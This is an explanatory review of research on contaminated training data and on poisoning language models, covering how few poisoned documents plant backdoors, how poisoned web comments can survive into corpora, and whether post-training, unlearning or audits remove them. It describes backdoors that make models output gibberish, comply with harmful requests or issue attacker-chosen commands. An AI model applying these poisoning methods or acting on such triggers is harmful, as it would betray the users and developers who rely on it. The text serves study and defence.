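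Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, some generator succeeds. Gold and Angluin had earlier shown that identifying K from examples is impossible for many simple collections. Generation is easier because the generator can avoid any string that might not belong to K.

The original game assumes perfect data. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary insert strings from outside K and omit strings in K. If the fraction of inserted strings among the first n tends to zero as n grows, generation remains possible for every countable collection, even with infinitely many insertions and omissions. If the fraction may stay at any constant above zero, generation is impossible for some collections, including some finite ones.

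A constant error rate of 1% can defeat every generator. In one example, each of 101 languages contains every whole number except those that leave a particular remainder when divided by 101, and each language omits a different remainder. The adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on, so just under 1% of the examples are wrong in the long run, whichever language is K. Every number is missing from one of the languages, so each output is a mistake if that language is K. Because there are only 101 languages, the generator must be wrong infinitely often for at least one of them. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that a collection that defeats every generator at this rate must contain more than 100 languages, or more than 1/c at a rate of c.

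If the error rate vanishes, the generator can rank the languages by priority. Each language starts with a priority set by its place in the list, and loses priority whenever too many of the examples so far fall outside it. The true language is penalised only finitely many times, so any language that keeps being penalised eventually falls below it. The generator finds the longest run of languages, starting from the top of the ranking, that have infinitely many strings in common, and produces one of those strings. This works because any finite group of languages that each fit all but a vanishing share of the examples must have almost all the examples in common. The same need not hold at a constant error rate, since the 101 languages above each fit 99% of the examples but have no string common to them all.

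The errors in that example agree with one another in the same sense as the false mathematical rules. Whichever language is taken as correct, the wrong examples all fit another candidate language.

### Covering more than a corner of the language

A generator can win this game without being useful. Mehrotra and colleagues describe one that, when asked for English, produces "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. The original algorithm has a similar weakness. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm builds a chain of languages that fit the data, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far down the chain. That language eventually lies inside K, so the output is valid, but it may be a very small part of K.

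Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei therefore also required density, meaning that the outputs must cover a positive share of K in the long run. With clean data, they achieved a share of at least one eighth for every countable collection. Mehrotra and colleagues show that the same share is still achievable with finitely many errors and omissions. They also show that with infinitely many errors, some collections allow no positive share, even if the error rate tends to zero.

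To see why, suppose the language K is either all the whole numbers or only the primes. The adversary reveals mostly primes but eventually includes every other number too, at a rate that falls towards zero. If K is the primes, these other numbers are rare errors, and a successful generator must eventually produce only primes. If K is all the whole numbers, the data contain no errors, but the generator sees the same sequence and so still produces only primes, which make up a vanishing share of K because they become rarer among larger numbers. If the number of errors were finite, the generator could avoid this, because non-primes that kept appearing would eventually rule out the primes.

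Density becomes possible again if easy examples come first. Suppose every language has a standard order from easy to hard, and if the n-th example belongs to K, the adversary must choose it from the first Mn strings in that order. A generator can cover a share of almost 1/(2M) for every countable collection when the error rate is vanishing. If we instead count everything the generator could produce at a given moment, the share is almost 1/M, and for some collections no method can do better.

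In the example with primes, this rule stops the adversary from making a list of all the whole numbers look like primes with rare errors. If M is 2 and K is all the whole numbers, the first million examples must come essentially from the numbers up to 2 million. Only 148,933 of these are prime, so at least 850,000 of the examples are not prime.

Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that curriculum learning, in which developers train models on easier material first, may also help real models cope with contaminated data. The theorem doesn't test this, because it assumes that the order of difficulty is fixed in advance and that the adversary follows it. In a neural network, the effect of a curriculum depends on how training changes the network's parameters.

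### How far the game is from real training

The guarantees hold only after some finite round, which could come after more examples than anyone will ever collect. No particular corpus can show whether its error rate tends to zero, since a dataset with 5% errors could be the start of a sequence whose rate vanishes or stays at 5%. There is no obvious reason for the error rate of web text to fall as developers collect more of it, so the favourable theorem may not apply. The unfavourable theorem applies to the worst case, and ordinary errors are often too disorganised to resemble another complete language.

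The game also has a stricter standard for success than developers expect a chatbot to meet, because the generator must eventually stop making mistakes altogether. Mehrotra and colleagues leave open what is possible if the generator can keep making mistakes at a rate that approaches zero. Their generators also consult the list of candidate languages directly, for example by checking whether a string belongs to a given language. A neural network has no such list and instead learns probabilities from its data.

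In one respect the game is much easier than real use, because the generator chooses what to produce and can avoid any subject on which the data conflict. It could win without ever mentioning the battle. A language model has to continue whatever text a user gives it, which may be a question about the battle's date.

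## How much deliberate poison changes a language model?

Web pages that give the right date for the battle counteract the wrong dates in the training data. An attacker can avoid this by tying the unwanted behaviour to a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains. Developers need to know how much poison such an attack takes and whether a larger corpus offers more protection.

Earlier pretraining experiments measured poison as a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, 0.1% would be about 155,000 of their poisoned documents, but they needed only 250.

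### Seventy-two models

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

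The backdoor test used 300 passages that the models had not seen. Each model continued the passages with and without the trigger, and the test compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for gibberish. A rise of 50 already means the text is noticeably damaged.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this 22-fold difference did not protect the largest model. In charts published by Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers helped run the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes.

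In the charts for the two largest models, the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, when perplexity started to climb. A model trained on 500 poisoned documents reached that number in the first quarter of training, and one trained on 250 reached it around halfway through. The second model had seen more clean text by then, but this made little difference.

Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden any dilution of the poison by their larger corpora. The runs with half and double the data help separate the two effects. At 600 million parameters, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether the corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. But this is only a fourfold range, so some dilution could still occur over a wider one.

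### Why more clean data did not dilute the poison

The contamination rate within a context, r(x), explains most of this result. When N poisoned documents and a fraction p of the n clean ones contain the trigger, the formula for r(x) becomes

r = N / (N + pn).

The table gives r for 250 poisoned documents, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per clean document. On that assumption, the smallest corpus has about 6 million clean documents and the largest about 260 million.

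| Clean documents that contain the context | r in the smallest corpus | r in the largest corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One in a billion | 99.998% | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 98% | 49% |
| One in 10,000 | 29% | 1% |

If clean text almost never contains the trigger, adding more of it provides almost no examples to counteract the poison, so the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the corpus. The percentage matters when the poison acts in a common context, because clean examples of that context increase with the corpus and the attacker has to add more poisoned documents to match them.

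A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly's group continued pretraining a half-trained model from the open Pythia family, with 6.9 billion parameters, using 0.1% to 5% poison. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate, counted over individual continuations, was about the same at every percentage.

They also trained three checkpoints of this model on batches that contained only poison. (A batch is the group of examples used to compute one change to the parameters.) The last checkpoint had been trained on four times as much clean data as the first, but all three reached a high success rate after four batches.

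Right after this poisoning, the models sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data soon corrected most of these mistakes, but the backdoor faded much more slowly.

### Why one document is not enough

If the clean data never contain the trigger, a single poisoned document makes r(x) 100%. But 100 poisoned documents failed, so r(x) cannot fully explain the result. It describes what an ideal learner would predict, and a network that sees each document about once may not get close to that prediction.

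Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A gradient step is the small change to the model's parameters after each batch. To look for this effect in the German experiment, they varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth).

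The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect. But when each poisoned batch contained more poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same success rate. This fits the hypothesis, because with 1,024 examples in a batch, 1,000 poisoned examples fill about ten batches at 10% and only two at 50%. The model also needed slightly fewer steps with the denser batches, though, so the number of steps does not determine success by itself either.

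In a real corpus, poisoned documents would be so sparse that two would rarely fall in the same batch. The number of poisoned documents would then nearly equal the number of training steps that include one, which may be why a simple count of poisoned documents predicts an attack's success so well.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the size of the steps. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. None of this explains why pretraining needed more than 100 documents rather than 10 or 10,000. The researchers present the gradient-step idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

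### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Each fine-tuning run takes little compute, so the researchers could do many more of them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They then added harmless examples to bring the total to between 1,000 and 100,000. The number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome almost completely.

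GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result on the language-switching task. At all three dataset sizes tested, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. That is at least 5% of a set of 1,000, but less than 0.1% of a set of 100,000.

The researchers searched for a formula that would fit these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they obtained

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

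where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. To reach a success rate s, the attacker needs 0.9^β = log(1/s) / log(n/2). The size of the dataset therefore enters only through the logarithm of a logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required β by about 5, whatever the target. The corresponding formula for Llama gives an increase of about 3.

The formula's other predictions are less reliable. It predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiments needed. The researchers also warn that small changes in the data can produce a different equation. But the raw results, like the formula, show only a weak dependence on dataset size.

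### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clean data can help a model learn a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German.

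The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. When they fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when no lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% of them were, and 0% when all of them were.

An image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers added a small white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then classified 9.8% of patched pictures of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

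In the poisoned lists, the trigger and the task always occur together. Nothing in the data shows that the name Michael matters, and the model can account for the lists by changing how it handles number tasks. Lists for other users rule this out. The researchers express the idea in a small regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%.

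The formula also implies a minimum amount of poison. Even with unlimited clean data, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples, 25% for 500 and 6% for 100. A trigger such as a name is a small part of the input, so it takes many examples for the name to gain much weight in training. This may be another reason why a handful of poisoned documents fail. But Clarke and colleagues chose c for illustration, so the formula does not predict the threshold. In their experiment with 100,000 clean lists, about 500 poisoned ones were enough.

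The clean data have to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced all the clean lists, the German answers disappeared. The researchers did not test pretraining, but an ordinary corpus contains plenty of text like the harmless openings of Souly's poisoned documents, so an attacker may not need to add contrasting clean examples.

Once batches contained fewer than one poisoned list on average, adding more clean lists lowered the attack's success rate instead of raising it. This does not happen in every setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo learnt its backdoor from fewer than 100 poisoned examples in 100,000, even though each batch held only one example.

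### Where the percentage matters

Dilution works better when clean and poisoned examples share a context. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Schrodi and others, in which one model passed a general preference to another through unrelated data. When 25% of the data came instead from a model without the preference, the transfer almost stopped. r(x) predicts a weaker transfer, since both models' data answered the same kind of prompt. But r fell only to 75%, so dilution reduced the transfer much more than the formula implies.

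Rando and Tramèr studied the poisoning of preference data, the human comparisons of answers that developers use in post-training. Their attack, meant to unlock harmful answers to any request, failed when less than about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. A rare trigger should keep r near 100% here too, so dilution doesn't obviously explain the failure. The reason may be that the poison reaches the language model only indirectly. The comparisons train a separate reward model, and the language model learns only from that model's scores.

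The clearest case for percentages is damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the corpus was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where ε is the contamination rate. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

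That is surprising, because simple theories predict an exponent of 2. If the training loss changes smoothly with ε, a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that movement. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. (The small effect of poison on a single neuron's clean accuracy, proportional to π², follows the same pattern.)

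Halder and colleagues show how heavy-tailed data can produce other exponents. Suppose clean values exceed u with probability u^(−q), and the learner clips every value at a limit τ. Clipping the clean tail shifts the mean by about τ^(−(q−1)), while the poison can shift it by about ετ. The two errors balance when τ is about ε^(−1/q), which makes each about ε^(1−1/q). For q = 2 this is √ε, the rate that trimmed means achieve when the clean data have only a finite variance. Squaring the error gives an increase in loss of order ε^(2−2/q).

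This result assumes many examples for each parameter. If the number of parameters grows in step with the number of examples, the exponent becomes q/(q+2). For q = 3, cutting the poison to a hundredth then reduces the damage only about 16-fold, compared with about 460-fold when there are many examples for each parameter. The researchers hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time has an effect similar to clipping, which could explain what they measured in language models.

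This kind of damage depends on ε, so a few hundred poisoned documents in a corpus of billions of tokens cannot cause much of it. But a backdoor can work without such damage. When Souly's group tested a backdoored Pythia model on seven standard benchmarks, its scores were within about one percentage point of the original model's.

### A more complicated behaviour

Producing gibberish and switching languages are easy to learn and measure. No model in the 72-model study had more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

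Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text containing a little poison, then post-trained them on clean data to become agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

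With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs. In each run, none of the roughly 32,000 samples (32 for each of about 1,000 prompts) contained the command. Each row of the table shows a single run with more poison and a rare string as the trigger.

| Parameters | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts with a success in 32 samples | Success per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
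| 0.6 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |

Neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned documents predicts the size of the effect in these results. The same 50,000 documents affected the middle-sized model much more than the other two, even though the smallest model had the highest percentage of poison. Chance may account for much of this. In three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison, the share of prompts with a success ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

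An ordinary kind of file path worked much better as a trigger than the rare string. At 0.1% poison, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 samples on 92.7% of prompts, and in 50.9% of individual samples. Such paths can occur in clean text, so r(x) alone would not predict a stronger effect. The test prompts may explain part of the difference. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is a natural answer, while the rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks.

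The failure of 250 documents is compatible with the result of Souly and colleagues, who tested their 72 models straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues could measure their backdoor only after post-training, because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent replies. Their 250 documents may have been too few to plant the backdoor, or clean training may have removed it. Their documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens compared with an average of 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained much less poisoned text. The 250-document result therefore covers one behaviour and one kind of document.

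### From a web comment to a training corpus

In these experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get it onto the web, into a crawler's collection and past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments posted on other people's web pages would reach the training data.

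They first searched about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found a comment system on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with planted text in stored copies of the pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed general rules about length, repetition and similar features, 40.4% of those passed language filters, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier. In total, 5.5% of the pages that entered the filters passed all of them.

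Multiplying the fractions for the three stages gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages.

The estimate is probably too high for comments that anyone could post. In a larger sample, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment systems accepted posts without an account, and the stored copies do not show whether a site blocks automated posting. Other developers' crawlers and filters may give different results. Text in automatically placed advertisements never reached the training data because crawlers did not collect it.

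The comments also averaged fewer than 40 words and sat inside pages of ordinary text, so getting 250 of them into a corpus is not equivalent to adding 250 of Souly's documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, only 1.2% of the planted gibberish survived, while claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents. Rewriting therefore almost completely removes the gibberish backdoor, which is the one with the best evidence that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough.

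Graf's group cite well-documented cases of bot networks and comment spam spreading misleading stories, but those campaigns targeted human readers rather than training data.

Researchers tested the effect of planted comments by pretraining models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included claims favouring one company over a rival. They used three pairs of companies and made the poison 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Without sampling any text, they compared the probabilities each model gave to 20 new statements per pair with those it gave to the same statements with the names swapped. Clean models gave the version favouring the attacker's company the higher probability in 52% to 55% of cases. At 0.1% poison, this share rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size.

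At lower poisoning rates, more poison in the same corpus had more effect. This seems to suggest that the percentage of poison determines its effect, though the larger models also trained on more text, at about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can compare models that saw similar amounts of poison at very different percentages.

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Share of tokens | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
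|---|---|---|---|
| about 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| about 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| about 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| about 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

Within each pair of rows, the percentage differs tenfold but the effect is almost the same. The number of poisoned examples thus predicts these shifts better than the percentage, even though the poison has no trigger. Web pages often mention Boeing and Airbus, one of the pairs tested, but few discuss which company pilots prefer, so r can be high for that narrow question. The larger models may also have learnt more from each example, which would mask some of the effect of dilution.

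Clean instruction tuning then undid most of the change. For the models with 0.1% poison, the rise in preference shrank to 7.4 points at 65 million parameters and 2.6 points at 1.3 billion.

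## Does clean training afterwards remove what the poison taught?

How much clean training weakens a planted behaviour depends largely on which contexts the clean examples contain. If it weakened every planted behaviour as much as it weakened the preferences between companies, developers could worry less about poison in pretraining data, because models go through post-training before release.

### What clean examples can correct

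Each training step changes a model according to its errors on the examples in that step. Clean examples therefore correct an unwanted behaviour only if they trigger it.

A model with just two parameters is enough to see what this means for a backdoor. Let the probability of the unwanted behaviour be

σ(a + bt), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Suppose that poisoning has left a at −5 and b at 10. The model then misbehaves 0.7% of the time without the trigger and 99.3% of the time with it. On a clean example, which has no trigger, the gradient of the loss is σ(a) for a and zero for b. Clean training never changes b, however long it lasts.

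Clean training lowers a, which affects the model's behaviour with and without the trigger. But the gradient σ(a) is also the rate at which the model still misbehaves without the trigger, so the correction slows down as the model improves. With a learning rate of 1, lowering a from −5 to −6 takes about 256 steps. Lowering it from −5 to −10, where the trigger works half the time, takes about 22,000 steps. If the model instead misbehaved 99.3% of the time without the trigger, about 160 steps of clean training would reduce this to 0.7%.

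In a real network, different contexts share many more parameters, so a backdoor may fade faster than this. But Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded only slowly under further clean training.

Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. It rewards or penalises what a model produces, so it cannot penalise an output that appears only after a trigger if no training prompt contains the trigger.

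### Four behaviours after post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poison added during pretraining survives post-training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safe answers, and used the same datasets for preference training (DPO).

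| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Appeared on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or a false claim | No | Preferences still shifted towards the attacker's choice |

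The researchers call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with unpoisoned models. Three of the four behaviours persisted by this fairly weak standard.

They also tried the gibberish attack with less poison. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was the lowest rate at which the attack clearly persisted. That rate amounts to a million tokens, a little more than twice the text in 250 of Souly's documents.

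The failure of the third attack partly fits the two-parameter model. Post-training included harmful requests with safe answers, so the clean data covered almost the same context as the poison, except for the trigger. But after post-training, the trigger still often made the models write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to write a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might learn this behaviour and keep it. Earlier researchers who planted backdoors by fine-tuning finished models found that safety training did not remove the backdoors.

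### A backdoor in an agent

Hu and colleagues used longer post-training. In their main experiment, they pretrained models of all three sizes on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They then trained each model in three clean stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which the planted command appeared at least once in 32 samples. The last column shows the percentage of individual samples that contained it after all three stages. Each figure is an average over three runs.

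| Trigger | Parameters | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single samples at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
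| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

None of the stages removed the backdoor. Preference training made almost no difference, and reinforcement learning lowered the rate slightly in five of the six rows. Clean fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the backdoor. In the largest model, the ordinary string produced the command on 30.2% of prompts before fine-tuning and on 92.0% after. The clean examples did not contain the command, but they taught the model the format of an agent's replies.

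The rates for 32 samples are useful for judging the risk from an attacker who gets many attempts, but less useful for judging the risk from a single request. They also don't show how unevenly the backdoor works across prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command in each sample, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 samples, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the command appeared in about 17% of samples.

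Results also varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model was more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%. All these figures are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, the largest model's final rates were 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one, so 0.1% poison does not guarantee a lasting backdoor.

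The poison had no visible effect on general ability. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they wrote exactly the right command on 11.5% of clean test tasks, and the clean model did so on 11.9%.

Post-training may also be too short for a backdoor to fade by itself. Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, including parameters that no clean example uses. With Hu and colleagues' pretraining settings, it would halve an unused parameter in about 7,000 steps at the highest learning rate, and pretraining lasted about 122,000 steps. But they used no weight decay in fine-tuning or preference training, and during reinforcement learning it would have shrunk an unused parameter by less than 0.01%.

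### Why some planted behaviours fade

In Hu's experiments, the backdoor was stronger in larger models after post-training. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for planted preferences. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of them, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

One possible reason is that the two experiments measured different things. Graf's group compared each model before and after fine-tuning. At 0.1% poison, the preference before fine-tuning was about equally strong at every size, so the larger models lost more of it. Hu's group could not make this comparison, because their models could not reply as agents before fine-tuning. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through post-training, but the larger models may instead have learnt it better during pretraining and then lost just as much of it as the smaller ones.

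Whether the poisoned behaviour depends on a trigger may also matter. A preference between two companies shows up in answers to ordinary questions, and the fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary conversations and safety examples. Even if none of these mentioned the companies, they changed how the model answered questions in general, and a larger model may learn more from the same examples. Such changes are less likely to affect a behaviour tied to a trigger.

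Zhang and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation neatly, because the preferences they planted also had no trigger, yet still had a measurable effect in models much larger than Graf's. The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues divided 100 million poisoned tokens among at least 50 comparisons, or at most 2 million tokens each. Graf's largest model was trained on roughly 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies and still lost most of the preference.

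Graf's figures after fine-tuning are also imprecise. Each score averages 60 comparisons, so the 2.6-point shift that remained in the largest model equals fewer than two comparisons. The decline with size is more convincing because it appeared with all three poison formats. With the plainest format, which had no speaker labels, the remaining shift fell from 9.0 points in the smallest model to −0.3 in the largest.

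An experiment could separate these explanations by planting both kinds of behaviour in the same models and measuring each before and after the same fine-tuning. It would also help to include a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training, which trains the model on more high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this stage affects poison.

### Removing poison that someone has found

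If a developer finds all the poisoned documents, the surest remedy is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. This is very expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They applied the methods to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and to a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on film reviews. No method removed every kind of poison.

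The simplest method is to continue training on the clean examples. It worked well against poison designed to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy. When 2.5% of the training images were poisoned, continued training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. But it usually failed when the poison made the classifier mislabel only a few images chosen by the attacker. Few clean images affect how the model labels those particular images, though all of them help restore overall accuracy.

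Other methods use the poisoned examples directly. Gradient ascent reverses normal training by changing the parameters to increase the loss on these examples. It reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Against the poison that lowered overall accuracy, it left the classifier at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures. The first is that poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than randomly chosen clean examples do, so reversing the change takes more steps. The second is that poisoned examples move the parameters in directions almost perpendicular to the gradients of clean examples, as happens with b in the two-parameter model. The researchers tested the second explanation only in a simple linear regression.

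*MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, also found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its details. For example, one method preserved a classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when unlearning 5,000.

Developers can rarely be sure that they have found all the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that when some of it is missed, even retraining fails, because the remaining poison plants the backdoor again. If an attacker had planted 500 documents like Souly's and the developer found half of them, the other 250 could still backdoor the new model. Schoepf and Foster propose an unlearning method for image classifiers that needs only some of the poisoned examples. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

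*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) combined unlearning with a search for the poison. Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned nine models to summarise documents, using data in which some summaries reversed the document's tone, changed a fact, or introduced toxic or biased language. These attacks had no trigger. The defence estimates how strongly each training example influences the model's loss on trusted documents, checks the most influential 20% for suspicious summaries, and applies gradient ascent to the examples that fail.

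With 10% poison, this unlearning procedure removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases. Retraining without the flagged examples removed it in every case. On small models, unlearning saved little time, taking 14 minutes compared with 18 for retraining. On the larger models, unlearning took about 8 minutes after a 3-hour search, while retraining took several hours.

Retraining succeeded even though the search had missed about a tenth of the poison. The remaining bad summaries had no trigger, so training on clean summaries of similar documents worked against them.

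An attacker who knows about this defence can weaken it. When the poisoned examples had a mix of high, medium and low influence, the search found 73.8% of them instead of 90.4%. The effect on unlearning is unclear, because the paper's introduction reports that the defence still recovers 78–82% of cases against such attackers, while its results section reports about 90%.

### Auditing a finished model

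People who download a model often can't inspect its training data, so they have to judge it by its behaviour. Thota and Nilizadeh designed an audit of this kind for summarisation models. It makes small changes to the first three sentences of a document, such as replacing words with synonyms, and measures how often the summary leaves those sentences out. The score is

(rate after the changes − rate before) / rate before.

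Clean models scored 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Models trained with 10% poison scored above 8 on average, and those with more poison scored higher. A threshold of 7.5 separated all the poisoned models from the clean ones. The audit works because the poison made the models rely more on the opening sentences of a document. This effect may not occur in models built for other tasks or trained with much less poison.

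Backdoors are harder to find. When Zhang and colleagues left the trigger out, models poisoned to produce gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones. Testing more prompts only tells an auditor more about that kind of prompt. If 32,000 independent samples drawn without the trigger contain no unwanted output, the rate of that output on similar prompts is probably below 0.01%, but it could still be 100% when the trigger is present.

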